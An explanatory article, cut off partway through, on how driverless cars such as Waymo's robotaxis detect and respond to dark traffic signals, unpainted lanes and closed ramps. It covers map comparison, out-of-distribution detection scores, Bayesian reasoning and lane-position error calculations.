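# How a driverless car should respond to dark traffic signals, missing lane markings and closed ramps

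## Three situations and the parts of a driverless car

A driverless car drives itself, with nobody at the wheel. The best-known examples in the United States are the robotaxis of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet. Waymo had nearly 4,000 of them in 15 metropolitan areas in 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. Each car carries a detailed map of the streets it serves and software trained on a lot of earlier driving. Streets change, and a car sometimes reaches a stretch of road that differs from the map, the training or both. Dark traffic signals, missing lane markings and closed ramps are three examples common enough that many human drivers have dealt with them.

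A passenger is crossing a city in a driverless car. On the first street, a road crew laid new asphalt yesterday and has not yet painted the lane markings, so the road has room for two lanes, or possibly three. A competent human driver slows a little, judges the lanes from the kerbs, the parked cars and the traffic in front, and keeps going. Further on, a power cut has put out the traffic signals at a large intersection. California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to stop as if there were STOP signs in all directions, then go cautiously when it is safe. Drivers who follow it take turns, as they would at a four-way stop. Finally, on the freeway, a line of cones blocks the exit the passenger needs. A human driver takes the next exit and arrives ten minutes late.

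Handling these situations takes no unusual skill, but each one disrupts a different part of a driverless car. The easiest way to see which part is to start by following the car through normal driving.

### One moment of driving

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, lists the parts of that task in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They include steering, speeding up and slowing down, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with its lights, horn and signals. Engineers commonly build such a system as a chain of steps, each passing its result to the next.

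A car approaching a green light at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres every second, so the system has to run the whole chain several times a second.

The chain starts with the sensors. Cameras supply colour and texture, lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar is good at measuring the speed of objects. In the next stage, perception, learned models turn the raw readings into a list of objects and their positions, such as a cyclist on the right, a pickup truck 40 metres ahead and a signal showing green.

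The car also needs its own position. Satellite positioning alone is too imprecise, because it can be wrong by several metres among tall buildings. An American traffic lane is typically about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 2 metres, which leaves less than a metre to spare on each side. Localisation finds a more precise position by comparing sensor data with a high-definition map, a stored, centimetre-scale map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals, and choosing the position where the two match best. Once the match is good, the map also provides information that the sensors cannot yet pick up, such as that the right-hand lane is about to become a turning lane.

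Prediction then estimates where everyone else will be over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably ride straight on but might swing left around a parked van, so the system assigns a probability to each possibility. The planner uses all of this to choose the car's path and speed, typically by comparing many candidate paths for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress. Control turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the process repeats with new sensor readings. Some developers train one large network to cover several of these steps at once, which makes the steps harder to separate in the software, but the car still has to get its position, the rules and its path right.

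The unpainted street affects localisation because the sensors can't find the lane lines on the map. The car can still locate itself by kerbs, poles and building fronts, which match the map. It would be worse if the crew came back and painted the lanes somewhere else, because the car would then follow the old lanes on its map even if it knew its position exactly.

A dark signal is a problem first for perception and then for the planner. The map shows a signal at the corner, but the cameras detect only its housing and no colour. The cause could be a power cut, a truck hiding the lamp or a camera fault, and each calls for different behaviour. If it is a power cut, the planner has to switch from determining right of way by signal colour to determining it by order of arrival. Prediction also gets harder because some other drivers will not stop.

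At a closed exit, the perception system must treat a row of eight cones as a barrier, even if some of the gaps are wide enough for a car. The planner must then reject a path that is still on the map. The passenger also needs a new route, but the California DMV leaves "selection of destinations and waypoints" out of its definition of the driving task. Route choice sits above the chain from sensors to planner, so the car must report the closure to software that finished its work before the trip began.

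### Who acts when the system cannot

One limit on every automated driving system is its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which engineers designed the car to operate. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to identify the domain and certify that it designed its cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The article is part of the set of rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

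A driverless car is also limited by the data on which engineers trained its models. An input unlike that data is called out-of-distribution. This is different from being outside the operational design domain, although people sometimes confuse the two. A dark signal on a mapped street on a clear evening can be inside the domain even though almost nothing in the training data resembles it. A freeway can be off limits to a particular car even when the training data includes many similar roads.

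The difference matters for fallback, which is what the system does when it can no longer drive normally. Under the California DMV's definition, fallback is called for when a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably or when the car leaves its operational design domain. A dead traffic light does not clearly meet either condition. Much depends on how the manufacturer defined the domain, so one driverless car might have to cross a dark intersection where another might have to fall back.

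When a trip cannot or should not continue, a driverless car's system brings it to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The definition doesn't specify where the car stops, so read literally, it allows a live traffic lane as well as a parking bay. A detour can make such a stop necessary even when the car is working properly. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that police or road authorities may need to send driverless trucks off a freeway onto an alternate route outside the trucks' domain, and that a truck might then have to move to a minimal risk condition.

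The level of automation determines whether a person has any part in this. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels, which run from 0 to 5. Three of them are relevant here.

At Level 2 the human is still the driver and must act at once when the lane lines vanish. An inattentive person is still the driver, because SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns roles by what the design expects of each party, whatever the person is actually doing. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, but somebody in the driver's seat, whom the California DMV calls the fallback-ready user, must be ready to take over when the system requests it. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) points out that the hand-over comes with some notice at Level 3 but not at Level 2.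 A Level 4 system performs its own fallback, which New Mexico's administrative code describes as "without any expectation that a user will respond to a request to intervene". A robotaxi with an empty front seat has to work this way, because its passenger has no duty to act at a dark signal and may not even hold a driving licence.

Remote assistance is advice or confirmation that a person sends from a distance while the car continues to drive itself. The California DMV allows a remote assistant to give the car information or revised goals, or to alert it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. If the assistant advises the car to go, the car must still find a gap in the traffic itself. Anyone who steers or brakes the car remotely in real time is a remote driver, which is a separate role in the rules.

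### Three kinds of novelty

People in the industry tend to call all such events "novel" or "edge cases", which obscures differences that matter to anyone preparing a car for them.

Dark signals are rare, but there is a rule for them. *When the Power is Off, Treat Signals as Stop Signs* (2019), from Caltrans, California's transport department, explains the rule to motorists, warns that an outage may leave signals either flashing red or completely dark, and tells drivers to obey emergency personnel over the lights. An engineer can therefore program the correct behaviour years before any car needs it. Recognising when the rule applies, and following it among people who may not, remain difficult.

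Repaving and closures make the map wrong. The rules of the road stay as they were, and the stored information has gone out of date, so the car has to give its sensors priority over its map. Somebody usually knew about the change in advance, too. Six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the work zones that they entered as "pre-planned". (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator.)

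Both kinds are foreseeable. A robotaxi may never encounter a power cut in service, but the people who write its requirements have all lived through one. Whether its makers should have prepared for a power cut depends little on whether one appears in the car's driving record, or even in its training data.

A car can also meet events that nobody described beforehand. Good examples are scarce, partly because describing an event takes it out of the category, and the examples people give are often less novel than they sound. Entrepreneur explains "edge case" as a situation so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for it, and applies the term to robotaxis that drove over exploding fireworks in San Francisco. Perhaps nobody had anticipated a lit firework in the lane, but fireworks were predictable there, because it was the Fourth of July and a nearby show had drawn more than 100,000 people.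 In a July letter to developers about cars that interfered with police, fire and ambulance crews, NHTSA (2026) similarly rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare or extreme edge cases.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the rolling road block, a routine police manoeuvre in which a highway patrol car switches on its lights and zigzags slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he moved to California. The first time he encountered it, he was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind because he reasoned that the officer probably didn't want to be passed. A Waymo in the same position tried to get past, and the patrol had to hold it back. Hogan explains that driving is a social behaviour as well as a set of rules. His own reaction fits that explanation, since he had no rule for the manoeuvre but could guess what the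 officer wanted.

A combination of ordinary things is a better example of an event that nobody has described in advance. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision that led to one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026. A car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Driving manuals cover hand signals, and cars often lose sight of people, but there are far too many such combinations for anyone to list. The California DMV makes some allowance for this by saying that a manufacturer's safety case may describe how testing covers both "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios".

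### Two opposite errors

In any of these events, a car can stop unnecessarily or continue when the road is closed or unsafe. Both happened in San Francisco on that same Fourth of July. At least two Waymos drove over fireworks, while others blocked intersections as the crowd tried to go home, leaving some people stuck behind them for more than three hours, according to Entrepreneur, which drew on New York Times reporting.

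A driverless car that comes to a stable stop can still be a hazard on a fast road. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* recounts a case from October 2025, when a routing mistake sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Unable to continue, the car stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles steered around it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a Honda SUV tried to steer around it too and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain. On city streets, a stopped car usually just blocks traffic, as a number of Waymos did when they shut down during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which BGR's *Driverless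 Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* recalls.

The same article in Understanding AI offers some evidence on which error is more common. One of its writers reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026, all serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo did make a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious. This evidence is limited because the descriptions came from Waymo's own reports to NHTSA, and crash reports miss errors of either kind that don't lead to a crash, such as when a car blocks a street for an hour without being hit or drives through an empty work zone unharmed. The review also ended in mid-March, a few weeks before the Phoenix closures.

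Evidence of cars that kept driving when they should have stopped comes mostly from recalls, which for Waymo are generally fleet-wide software updates filed with NHTSA. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) covers one that potentially affected 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, a car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. That description suggests that the sensors and perception worked and the car then made the wrong choice. BGR reports that one unoccupied Waymo tried to drive along a flooded road and ended up in a creek. Closed freeway lanes have been a more lasting problem, leading to repeated recalls and, as The Straits Times reports, a California ban on Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026.

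Fixing one error can easily make the other more likely. The simplest fix for the flooding defect would be to stop for any standing water, but cars would then stop on fast roads after ordinary rain, with traffic coming up behind them as it did on US 101.

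## How the car notices that the road has changed

A car's software has to detect that the road has changed before it can choose between stopping and driving on. The two main methods are to compare the sensor data with the high-definition map and flag any mismatch, or to measure how unfamiliar an input is to one of the car's learned models. The map comparison suits missing lane lines and dark signals, because the map shows where lines and signals should be. An unfamiliarity score suits things that no map lists, such as a ladder in the road.

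### Comparing the street with the map

Once localisation has established the car's position, the software calculates where each mapped item within range should appear in the camera image or lidar scan, and searches for it there. A mapped item may be gone if the sensors can't find it, and anything they detect that isn't on the map may be new. On the freshly paved street, only the lane lines are missing, which suggests repaving much more than a faulty camera.

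Many mismatches have ordinary causes, though. A parked van can hide a stretch of kerb, and a heading error of half a degree makes a kerb 40 metres ahead appear to have moved sideways by about 35 centimetres. *SceneEdited* (2025), a data set for updating city maps, describes comparisons that use images, three-dimensional point clouds or both, and warns that image-based ones in particular may be geometrically imprecise or misaligned. Software can filter out some of these errors by checking whether something blocks the line of sight and whether the mismatch persists as the car moves. It can't wait long, because a car travelling at 13 metres a second reaches a mismatch first detected 40 metres away in about three seconds.

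The method is also a little circular, because the car uses the map to find its position and then uses that position to check the map. If a crew repainted every lane half a metre to the left, a localisation system that relied heavily on lane lines could place the car half a metre off, and the new lines would then seem to match the map. *RTMap* (2025) presents a system that estimates position and detects map changes together, pooling observations from many trips along the same road. Pooling reduces the weight of one car's odd reading, but it helps later cars more than the first to reach a change. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem.

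Even a perfect comparison of the road with the map would cover only what is on the map. It can miss a ramp closed by cones, because the asphalt, the lines and the barrier can all still match the map exactly.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

The simplest unfamiliarity score uses a model's confidence. A model that classifies objects produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The detector takes the highest probability and treats a low value as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution.

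Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, which is a weakness. Suppose a model has three classes: car, cyclist and pedestrian. It might give an ordinary car the raw scores 12, 4 and 3, and a mattress in the road 2, −6 and −7. The gaps are identical, so the model would label both "car" with a probability of 99.95%.

The energy score avoids this by using the size of the raw scores as well. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

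E(x) = −T · log( e^(f₁/T) + e^(f₂/T) + … + e^(fₙ/T) )

Here f₁ to fₙ are the raw scores for input x, and T, the temperature, is a constant that engineers choose. With T set to 1, the car's energy is about −12 and the mattress's about −2. Higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input, so the mattress now stands out. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a mattress will get low raw scores. If it scored 12, 4 and 3, it would pass both tests.

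Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this problem has no simple fix. Their example is a classifier for cats and dogs that confidently mislabels an aeroplane because the plane has some feature that separates cats from dogs. They tested 14 image models with several confidence-based scores, including energy. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images, the scores also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. A model can also be uncertain how to label an ordinary photograph because it contains several objects, even though the model has seen plenty of similar photographs.

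Another approach is to train several copies of a model and measure how much they disagree. The copies should agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little. Li and colleagues object that the copies also converge as the training data grows, so they can agree about inputs that none of them has seen, which is a drawback for a company with millions of miles of recordings. Running several networks at once also takes more computing power. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, judge such ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation but useful for checking a model beforehand.

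A third family of scores uses the network's features, the long list of numbers it computes from an image before choosing a label. Images of the same class tend to have similar features and so form clusters. The detector measures how far a new input lies from the nearest cluster, usually adjusting for how widely that cluster spreads in each direction. This fails if the network never learned the features that set the new input apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance score ranked a dog as stranger than an ordinary image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell dogs from cats.

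All of these scores have trouble with familiar objects in an unfamiliar combination. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, give the example of a fire hose. A car need not respond to a hose coiled on a fire engine, but it must stop before one lying full of water across the lane. A stop sign normally requires the car to stop, but the car should ignore one printed on a billboard. A perception system can label the printed sign correctly, with high confidence, and still cause the car to brake on an open road.

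In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) tested an anomaly detector in a driving simulator. They stored the features of image patches from ordinary drives and flagged any new frame with a patch unlike all the stored ones. When the anomaly was a stop sign on a billboard, the basic version detected it in 4% of the relevant frames and raised false alarms on 41% of the normal ones. When the anomaly was a truck carrying traffic lights, the detector sometimes flagged only the truck, because it was a Cybertruck and the stored drives contained none, and missed the odd combination of truck and lights. A better version grouped patches into whole objects and discarded tiny detections. It found 17% of the billboard cases and 54% of the truck cases, with false alarms on 11% and 17% of normal frames respectively.

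An unfamiliar appearance may also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues separate changes in how things look, such as night falling on a model that learned from daytime images, from changes in what there is to recognise, such as a new kind of road sign. Fresh black asphalt looks different but is still road, and the car should recognise it as such. Li and colleagues make the same distinction and found that detecting new kinds of things can conflict with recognising familiar things that look different. Outlier exposure, a common way to improve detection, trains a model to be uncertain about a collection of odd images. In their tests, it lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

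### Inferring a power cut from a missing light

The car's only evidence that a signal has gone dark is that its camera detects no light from it. A working signal can also look dark if something blocks the view, the camera fails, or low sun behind the signal washes out the lamp. Many signals use LEDs, which can pulse faster than people notice, so a short exposure may fall between two pulses and record a working lamp as dark.

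*Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists what a system must work out at a signal: where the signal is, how its lamps are arranged, which lamp is on, whether the reading stays consistent over time, and whether the signal applies to the car's lane. A power cut disrupts only the car's ability to read the lamps. The map can still supply the signal's location, its lamp layout and the lane it applies to.

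Software can give the same output for a power cut and a failed detection, as it did in an older research car called IARA. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019) describes how, within 100 metres of a mapped signal, the system calculated where the signal should appear in the image and looked for a detection near that point. If it found none, or couldn't recognise the colour, it reported the state as "off". The car then slowed, to a complete stop if necessary, as it did for red.

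*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that a car that expects a traffic light but can't find it might assume the light is red. It discusses a detector that generally erred by missing lights, including a red one behind a passing lorry, and seldom confused red with green. Assuming red keeps the car from crossing on a red light that its cameras missed. During a power cut, though, a car with no further rule would keep waiting because the light can't turn green.

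Bayes' rule shows how much a missing light should change the car's estimate. These numbers are illustrative. Suppose that one in every 1,000 signals the car approaches is dark, so the prior probability of an outage is 0.001. If the signal is dark, the system reports no light with probability 0.99. If it is lit, the system still reports no light with probability 0.001, because of glare, a blocked view or a fault. Then:

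P(dark | no light) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.50

The detector mistakes a lit signal for a dark one only once in 1,000 cases, but outages are just as rare, so a dark reading is about as likely to be an error as an outage. If the car switched to the four-way-stop rule at this point, the signal would be working about half the time, and the car might enter on red while cross traffic had a green light.

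Now suppose that the car receives news of a regional outage, which raises the prior to 0.9. The same camera reading gives:

P(dark | no light) = (0.99 × 0.9) / (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1) ≈ 0.9999

News of a blackout removes nearly all doubt about whether a traffic signal is dark, even with the same camera. An operator can supply this information by marking the blackout area for its cars, as Waymo has done.

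The result also depends heavily on the viewing conditions. If low sun raised the chance of missing a lit signal from 0.001 to 0.05, the probability of an outage would be only about 0.02 at the original prior. A second signal head with no light would raise the original 0.50 to about 0.999 if the two readings were independent. Often they aren't, because the same sun or dead camera can affect both. Better evidence comes from a source that fails for different reasons. A second camera can expose a fault in the first, and lidar can show whether a lorry is in front of the signal. At night, unlit street lamps and shop windows also suggest an outage.

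### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these methods produces a number, and engineers have to choose the threshold above which the car reacts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, calls the threshold part of the system design, because moving it changes how many ordinary inputs the detector rejects and how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. Lowering it catches more real changes but produces more false alarms. If the car stops at every alarm, a false alarm makes it stop unnecessarily and a missed change lets it drive on when it shouldn't, the same two errors as before.

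The choice is harder than it looks from the error rates, because real cases are rare. Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 shows something the car must handle differently, and a detector catches 95% of those frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. In a million frames there are 100 real cases, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 ordinary frames, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

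Requiring an alarm to persist for several frames removes brief errors, but not those caused by glare that lasts for the whole approach. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing the performance requirement as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, so that developers can measure it. Meeting the requirement on a test set doesn't guarantee the same performance elsewhere, because a threshold tuned on one city's streets in summer may behave differently in another city in the snow.

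### Test results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent tests on road scenes measure whether a detector can find unknown objects on or near the road, such as boxes and lost cargo, so they give only indirect evidence of how well it would notice dark signals or missing paint. The usual measure, FPR95, follows the form that Hodge and colleagues recommend. Researchers set the detector's threshold so that it finds 95% of the pixels belonging to unknown objects, then report the percentage of ordinary pixels that it wrongly flags.

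*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) collects results for two sets of real photographs. SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow. The version of LostAndFound used in the paper has 1,043 images, with lighting and cameras similar to those in the usual training set. The table gives the FPR95 (lower is better) for several methods.

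| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 16.60% | 33.20% |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 77.20% | 82.03% |
| Density of internal features | 46.38% | 10.36% |
| RbA with outlier exposure | 0.08% | 22.57% |
| Softmax entropy on DINOv2 | 4.27% | 14.86% |
| Maximised entropy on DINOv2, with outlier exposure | 0.99% | 1.15% |

RbA flags pixels that don't fit any known class. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the classes. DINOv2 is a large vision model trained on 142 million images. Ensemble disagreement did worst on both sets. The feature-based score did much better on LostAndFound, whose images resemble the training data, than on the more varied obstacle track. A stronger underlying network and outlier exposure both reduced false alarms, but methods that did well on one set didn't always do well on another.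 RbA's false-alarm rate went from almost zero to more than one pixel in five, and the rate for another method in the survey went from 0.20% to 100%.

Some newer results are lower still. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 0.06% on the Lost & Found part of the Fishyscapes benchmark, where softmax confidence gets 10.36%, and 0.27% on the Static part. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes out of their survey, partly because the unknown objects in Static are pasted into street scenes, much like the images used in outlier exposure. On RoadAnomaly, which has only 60 images, *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists 2.11% for the best method and 61.55% for its own, which needs no extra training.

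Lidar results are weaker. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 real driving scenes in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night, with objects such as ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes on or beside the road. When set to catch 95% of the unknown points, their best detector also wrongly flagged 32.66% of the known ones (its FPR95). When they chose the threshold on one group of scenes, with the same 95% target, and applied it to another, only about one flagged point in 100 belonged to an unknown object. The alarms also overwrote correct labels for roads, cars and buildings, and the average accuracy score for known classes fell from 40.99% to 22.98%. Adding cameras didn't reliably help. It raised one lidar network's score on familiar scenes by more than 13 points, but the network got worse at separating unknown objects from known ones, whichever of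 the five unfamiliarity scores was used.

A detector's test score can depend more on which part of the image is counted than on the detection method. Standard road tests usually ignore everything outside the road and pavement. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, ran a fast version of a leading detector on LostAndFound under that rule and got an FPR95 of 1.81%. When they counted the whole image, the figure rose to 70.49% because the detector raised so many false alarms away from the road. A car could ignore alarms from the sky, trees and buildings, but traffic signals also appear in that part of the image.

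## Driving where the lane markings are gone

A driverless car can detect that lane lines are missing from a freshly paved street by comparing the street with its map. It still needs to follow a lane, because the drivers around it expect it to keep to a predictable path. A human driver works out the lane from whatever cues remain, and a driverless car has to do much the same with its sensors and map.

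### How the car finds a painted lane

A lane line is long and thin, so the rectangular boxes that software draws around cars and pedestrians describe it badly. *GFSR* (2026), a lane detector for camera images, describes a line by its starting point, its angle and its horizontal position at evenly spaced heights in the image. The network starts with template lines, shifts each one to fit the image and gives it a confidence between 0 and 1. It then discards the lines whose confidence is below a threshold.

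In earlier detectors of this type, the confidence measured only how likely a line was to exist, so a detector could give high confidence to a line it had put in the wrong place. *GFSR* adds a second output that predicts how well the template overlaps the real line. In simplified form, its score is the confidence multiplied by the predicted overlap. For example, a candidate with a confidence of 0.95 and a predicted overlap of 0.5 scores about 0.48, while one with a confidence of 0.80 and a predicted overlap of 0.9 scores 0.72 and ranks higher despite its lower confidence.

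Lidar can detect lane lines because road paint usually contains tiny glass beads that reflect light back towards its source, so a laser pulse returns more strongly from a line than from the asphalt around it. *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 80.95% for a lidar method. F1 combines the share of detected lines that are real with the share of real lines detected. The method could trace lines up to 40 metres ahead, or 25 metres in bad weather, even where glare or rain made them hard to see. Its failures included cases where markings were worn or missing.

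The third source is the stored map. Waymo (2020) describes how its staff drive sensor-equipped cars down every street and turn the lidar data into a map that includes the positions of the lane lines. The mapped lines help the car locate itself and also define the lane it should follow.

### What repaving removes and what it leaves

New asphalt covers the lane paint that cameras and lidar detect. It can also affect localisation systems that match the brightness pattern of the whole road surface, because it covers the old patches and stains too.

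Repaving leaves kerbs, barriers, poles and building fronts in place, although an extra layer of asphalt can make the kerbs a few centimetres lower. It also has no effect on satellite positioning. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded highway work zones with a car whose receiver used correction signals to reach an accuracy of about 1 centimetre. That accuracy requires a clear view of the sky, which a street between tall buildings doesn't offer.

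A car can find its sideways position from a long, straight kerb, but the kerb gives almost no information about how far along the street the car is. Poles and building corners help with the distance along the street. Sideways position matters more for staying in a lane, and it is usually the more accurate of the two. In tests of *RTMap* on real streets, the average error was 0.125 metres sideways and 0.633 metres along the road. Most of those streets had lane lines, though, so a car on fresh, unmarked asphalt would probably do worse.

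A car that relied on a camera alone would lose much more. CULane, a standard test for lane detectors, has a "no line" category, in which people drew the lanes from context because the paint was missing or too faint to see. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026) gives results for two networks. ERFNet's F1 score was 91.48% on normal scenes, 68.07% at night and 46.76% with no line. ENet's fell from 89.27% on normal scenes to 42.42% with no line. Missing paint lowered both networks' scores more than darkness did. The paper's training method added only about one percentage point to each "no line" score. These are light networks for low-power hardware, and a stronger detector might do better.

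In the United States, 86.3% of model year 2023 vehicles have lane keeping assist, a camera-based system that helps a human driver stay in lane, according to a figure cited by Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *Silence Is Not Assurance*. They studied 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 models from three manufacturers to find out whether the dashboard reliably shows when the system has lost the lane.

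One study used a statistical model to infer whether the lane markings were detectable in each second, since this can't be known for certain. The model combined three imperfect signals: the dashboard display, the confidence of a separate vision system watching the same road, and the driver's steering. The display reported a problem in only an estimated 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to detect. In half of the episodes where the separate system had low confidence, the display never reported a problem. When the display reported no problem despite the other system's low confidence, and the driver wasn't in control, the car's side-to-side variation over the next three seconds was about 60% larger than when the two systems agreed.

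The estimate assumes that the three signals make independent errors, which is doubtful for two cameras facing the same glare, so the display could be less reliable than the 47% implies. A driverless car can't leave the problem to a driver, so it needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty.

### Rebuilding the lane

The car starts by finding its position from the features that remain. It should leave out the missing lines when it matches its map to the road, because the software might otherwise pair an old line with something else. *RTMap* provides some evidence that this improves accuracy. Its average sideways error was 0.125 metres when it filtered out the outdated parts of the map and 0.163 metres, or 30% more, when it didn't.

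With a position and a heading, the software can project the old lanes from the map onto the bare road. If the car is at (x, y) with heading θ, a point (X, Y) on an old lane line lies at these distances from it:

forward = (X − x) · cos θ + (Y − y) · sin θ

left = −(X − x) · sin θ + (Y − y) · cos θ

An error in θ has a larger effect on lines farther from the car. At 30 metres ahead, the average heading error in the same *RTMap* test, 0.317 degrees, would shift a line sideways by about 17 centimetres, on top of any error in the car's position. The car can correct this as it gets closer.

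A map can include lanes that are not painted on the road. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced a data set of streets, some with outdated maps, in which lane boundaries without matching paint are labeled "implicit". A car on fresh asphalt could label the old boundaries implicit too, so that it keeps the lanes in its map but no longer expects to detect the lines.

The car should next check the projected lanes against the edges of the road. If an old lane now runs through a kerb or a new barrier, the car should reject it. If everything fits, the projection is more likely to be right, but the road authority may intend a different layout that fits the same width. For example, kerbs 9.6 metres apart leave room for three lanes of 3.2 metres, but also for two lanes of 3.6 metres and a 2.4-metre strip for parking.

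Other vehicles can help show where the lanes are. If five cars have passed in two steady streams, the road is probably working as two lanes, whatever the map shows. Map research also explores using driven paths in place of paint. *D2HDMap* (2026) proposes a stored map of drivelines, which are not visible on the road, as a starting point for predicting the rest of the lane map. Live traffic is less dependable than a stored map. Everyone may be swerving around the same parked van, and on a newly paved street the drivers in front are also guessing where the lanes are.

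When the map and the traffic give roughly similar positions for the lane centre, the software can average them, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. The usual weights are proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error. If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres for the map and 0.4 metres for the traffic, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Traffic running half a metre to the left of the mapped centre would then move the car's estimate 10 centimetres to the left.

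Averaging only makes sense if both estimates refer to the same lane. If they differ by 1.8 metres, which is half a lane, the average would put the car where neither estimate puts a lane. The software should then treat the two layouts as alternatives, and the car should drive where both would allow it until it has better evidence.

As the uncertainty grows, the car should slow down and leave more space. At a lower speed, it travels less distance between corrections. A longer gap in front lets the sensors detect more of the kerb and road surface, and more room at the side allows for an error in the car's own position or a neighbouring vehicle's. Slowing down also carries a risk on a fast road, because drivers behind may not expect it.

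### How much error a lane can absorb

An illustrative calculation shows why a few centimetres matter. A car 2.1 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.75 metres to spare on each side. Suppose the car steers perfectly towards the place it takes to be the lane centre, so that the only error is in its sideways position, and suppose this error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability that part of the car is over a boundary is:

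P = 2 · (1 − Φ(0.75 / σ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The table also covers a street where the crew has moved the lanes half a metre but the car still aims for the old centre, leaving 0.25 metres of clearance on one side and 1.25 on the other.

| Standard deviation of position error | Over a boundary, map correct | Over a boundary, lanes moved 0.5 m |
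|---|---|---|
| 0.14 m | Less than 0.00001% | 4% |
| 0.25 m | 0.3% | 16% |
| 0.40 m | 6% | 27% |

If the map is correct, an error of 0.14 metres almost never puts the car over a lane boundary. With an error of 0.40 metres, the car is over a boundary about 6% of the time. These errors tend to persist, so that 6% might be one long stretch over the line rather than many brief crossings.

The outdated map, shown in the last column, matters at least as much. A car with a 0.14-metre position error and an outdated map is over the new boundary almost as often as a car with a 0.40-metre error and a correct map. Better localisation helps as long as the shift leaves some margin. In the last column, reducing the error from 0.40 to 0.14 metres lowers the probability from 27% to 4%. But if the crew had moved the lanes by more than 0.75 metres, even a car with no position error would be over the new boundary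 when it aimed for the old centre.

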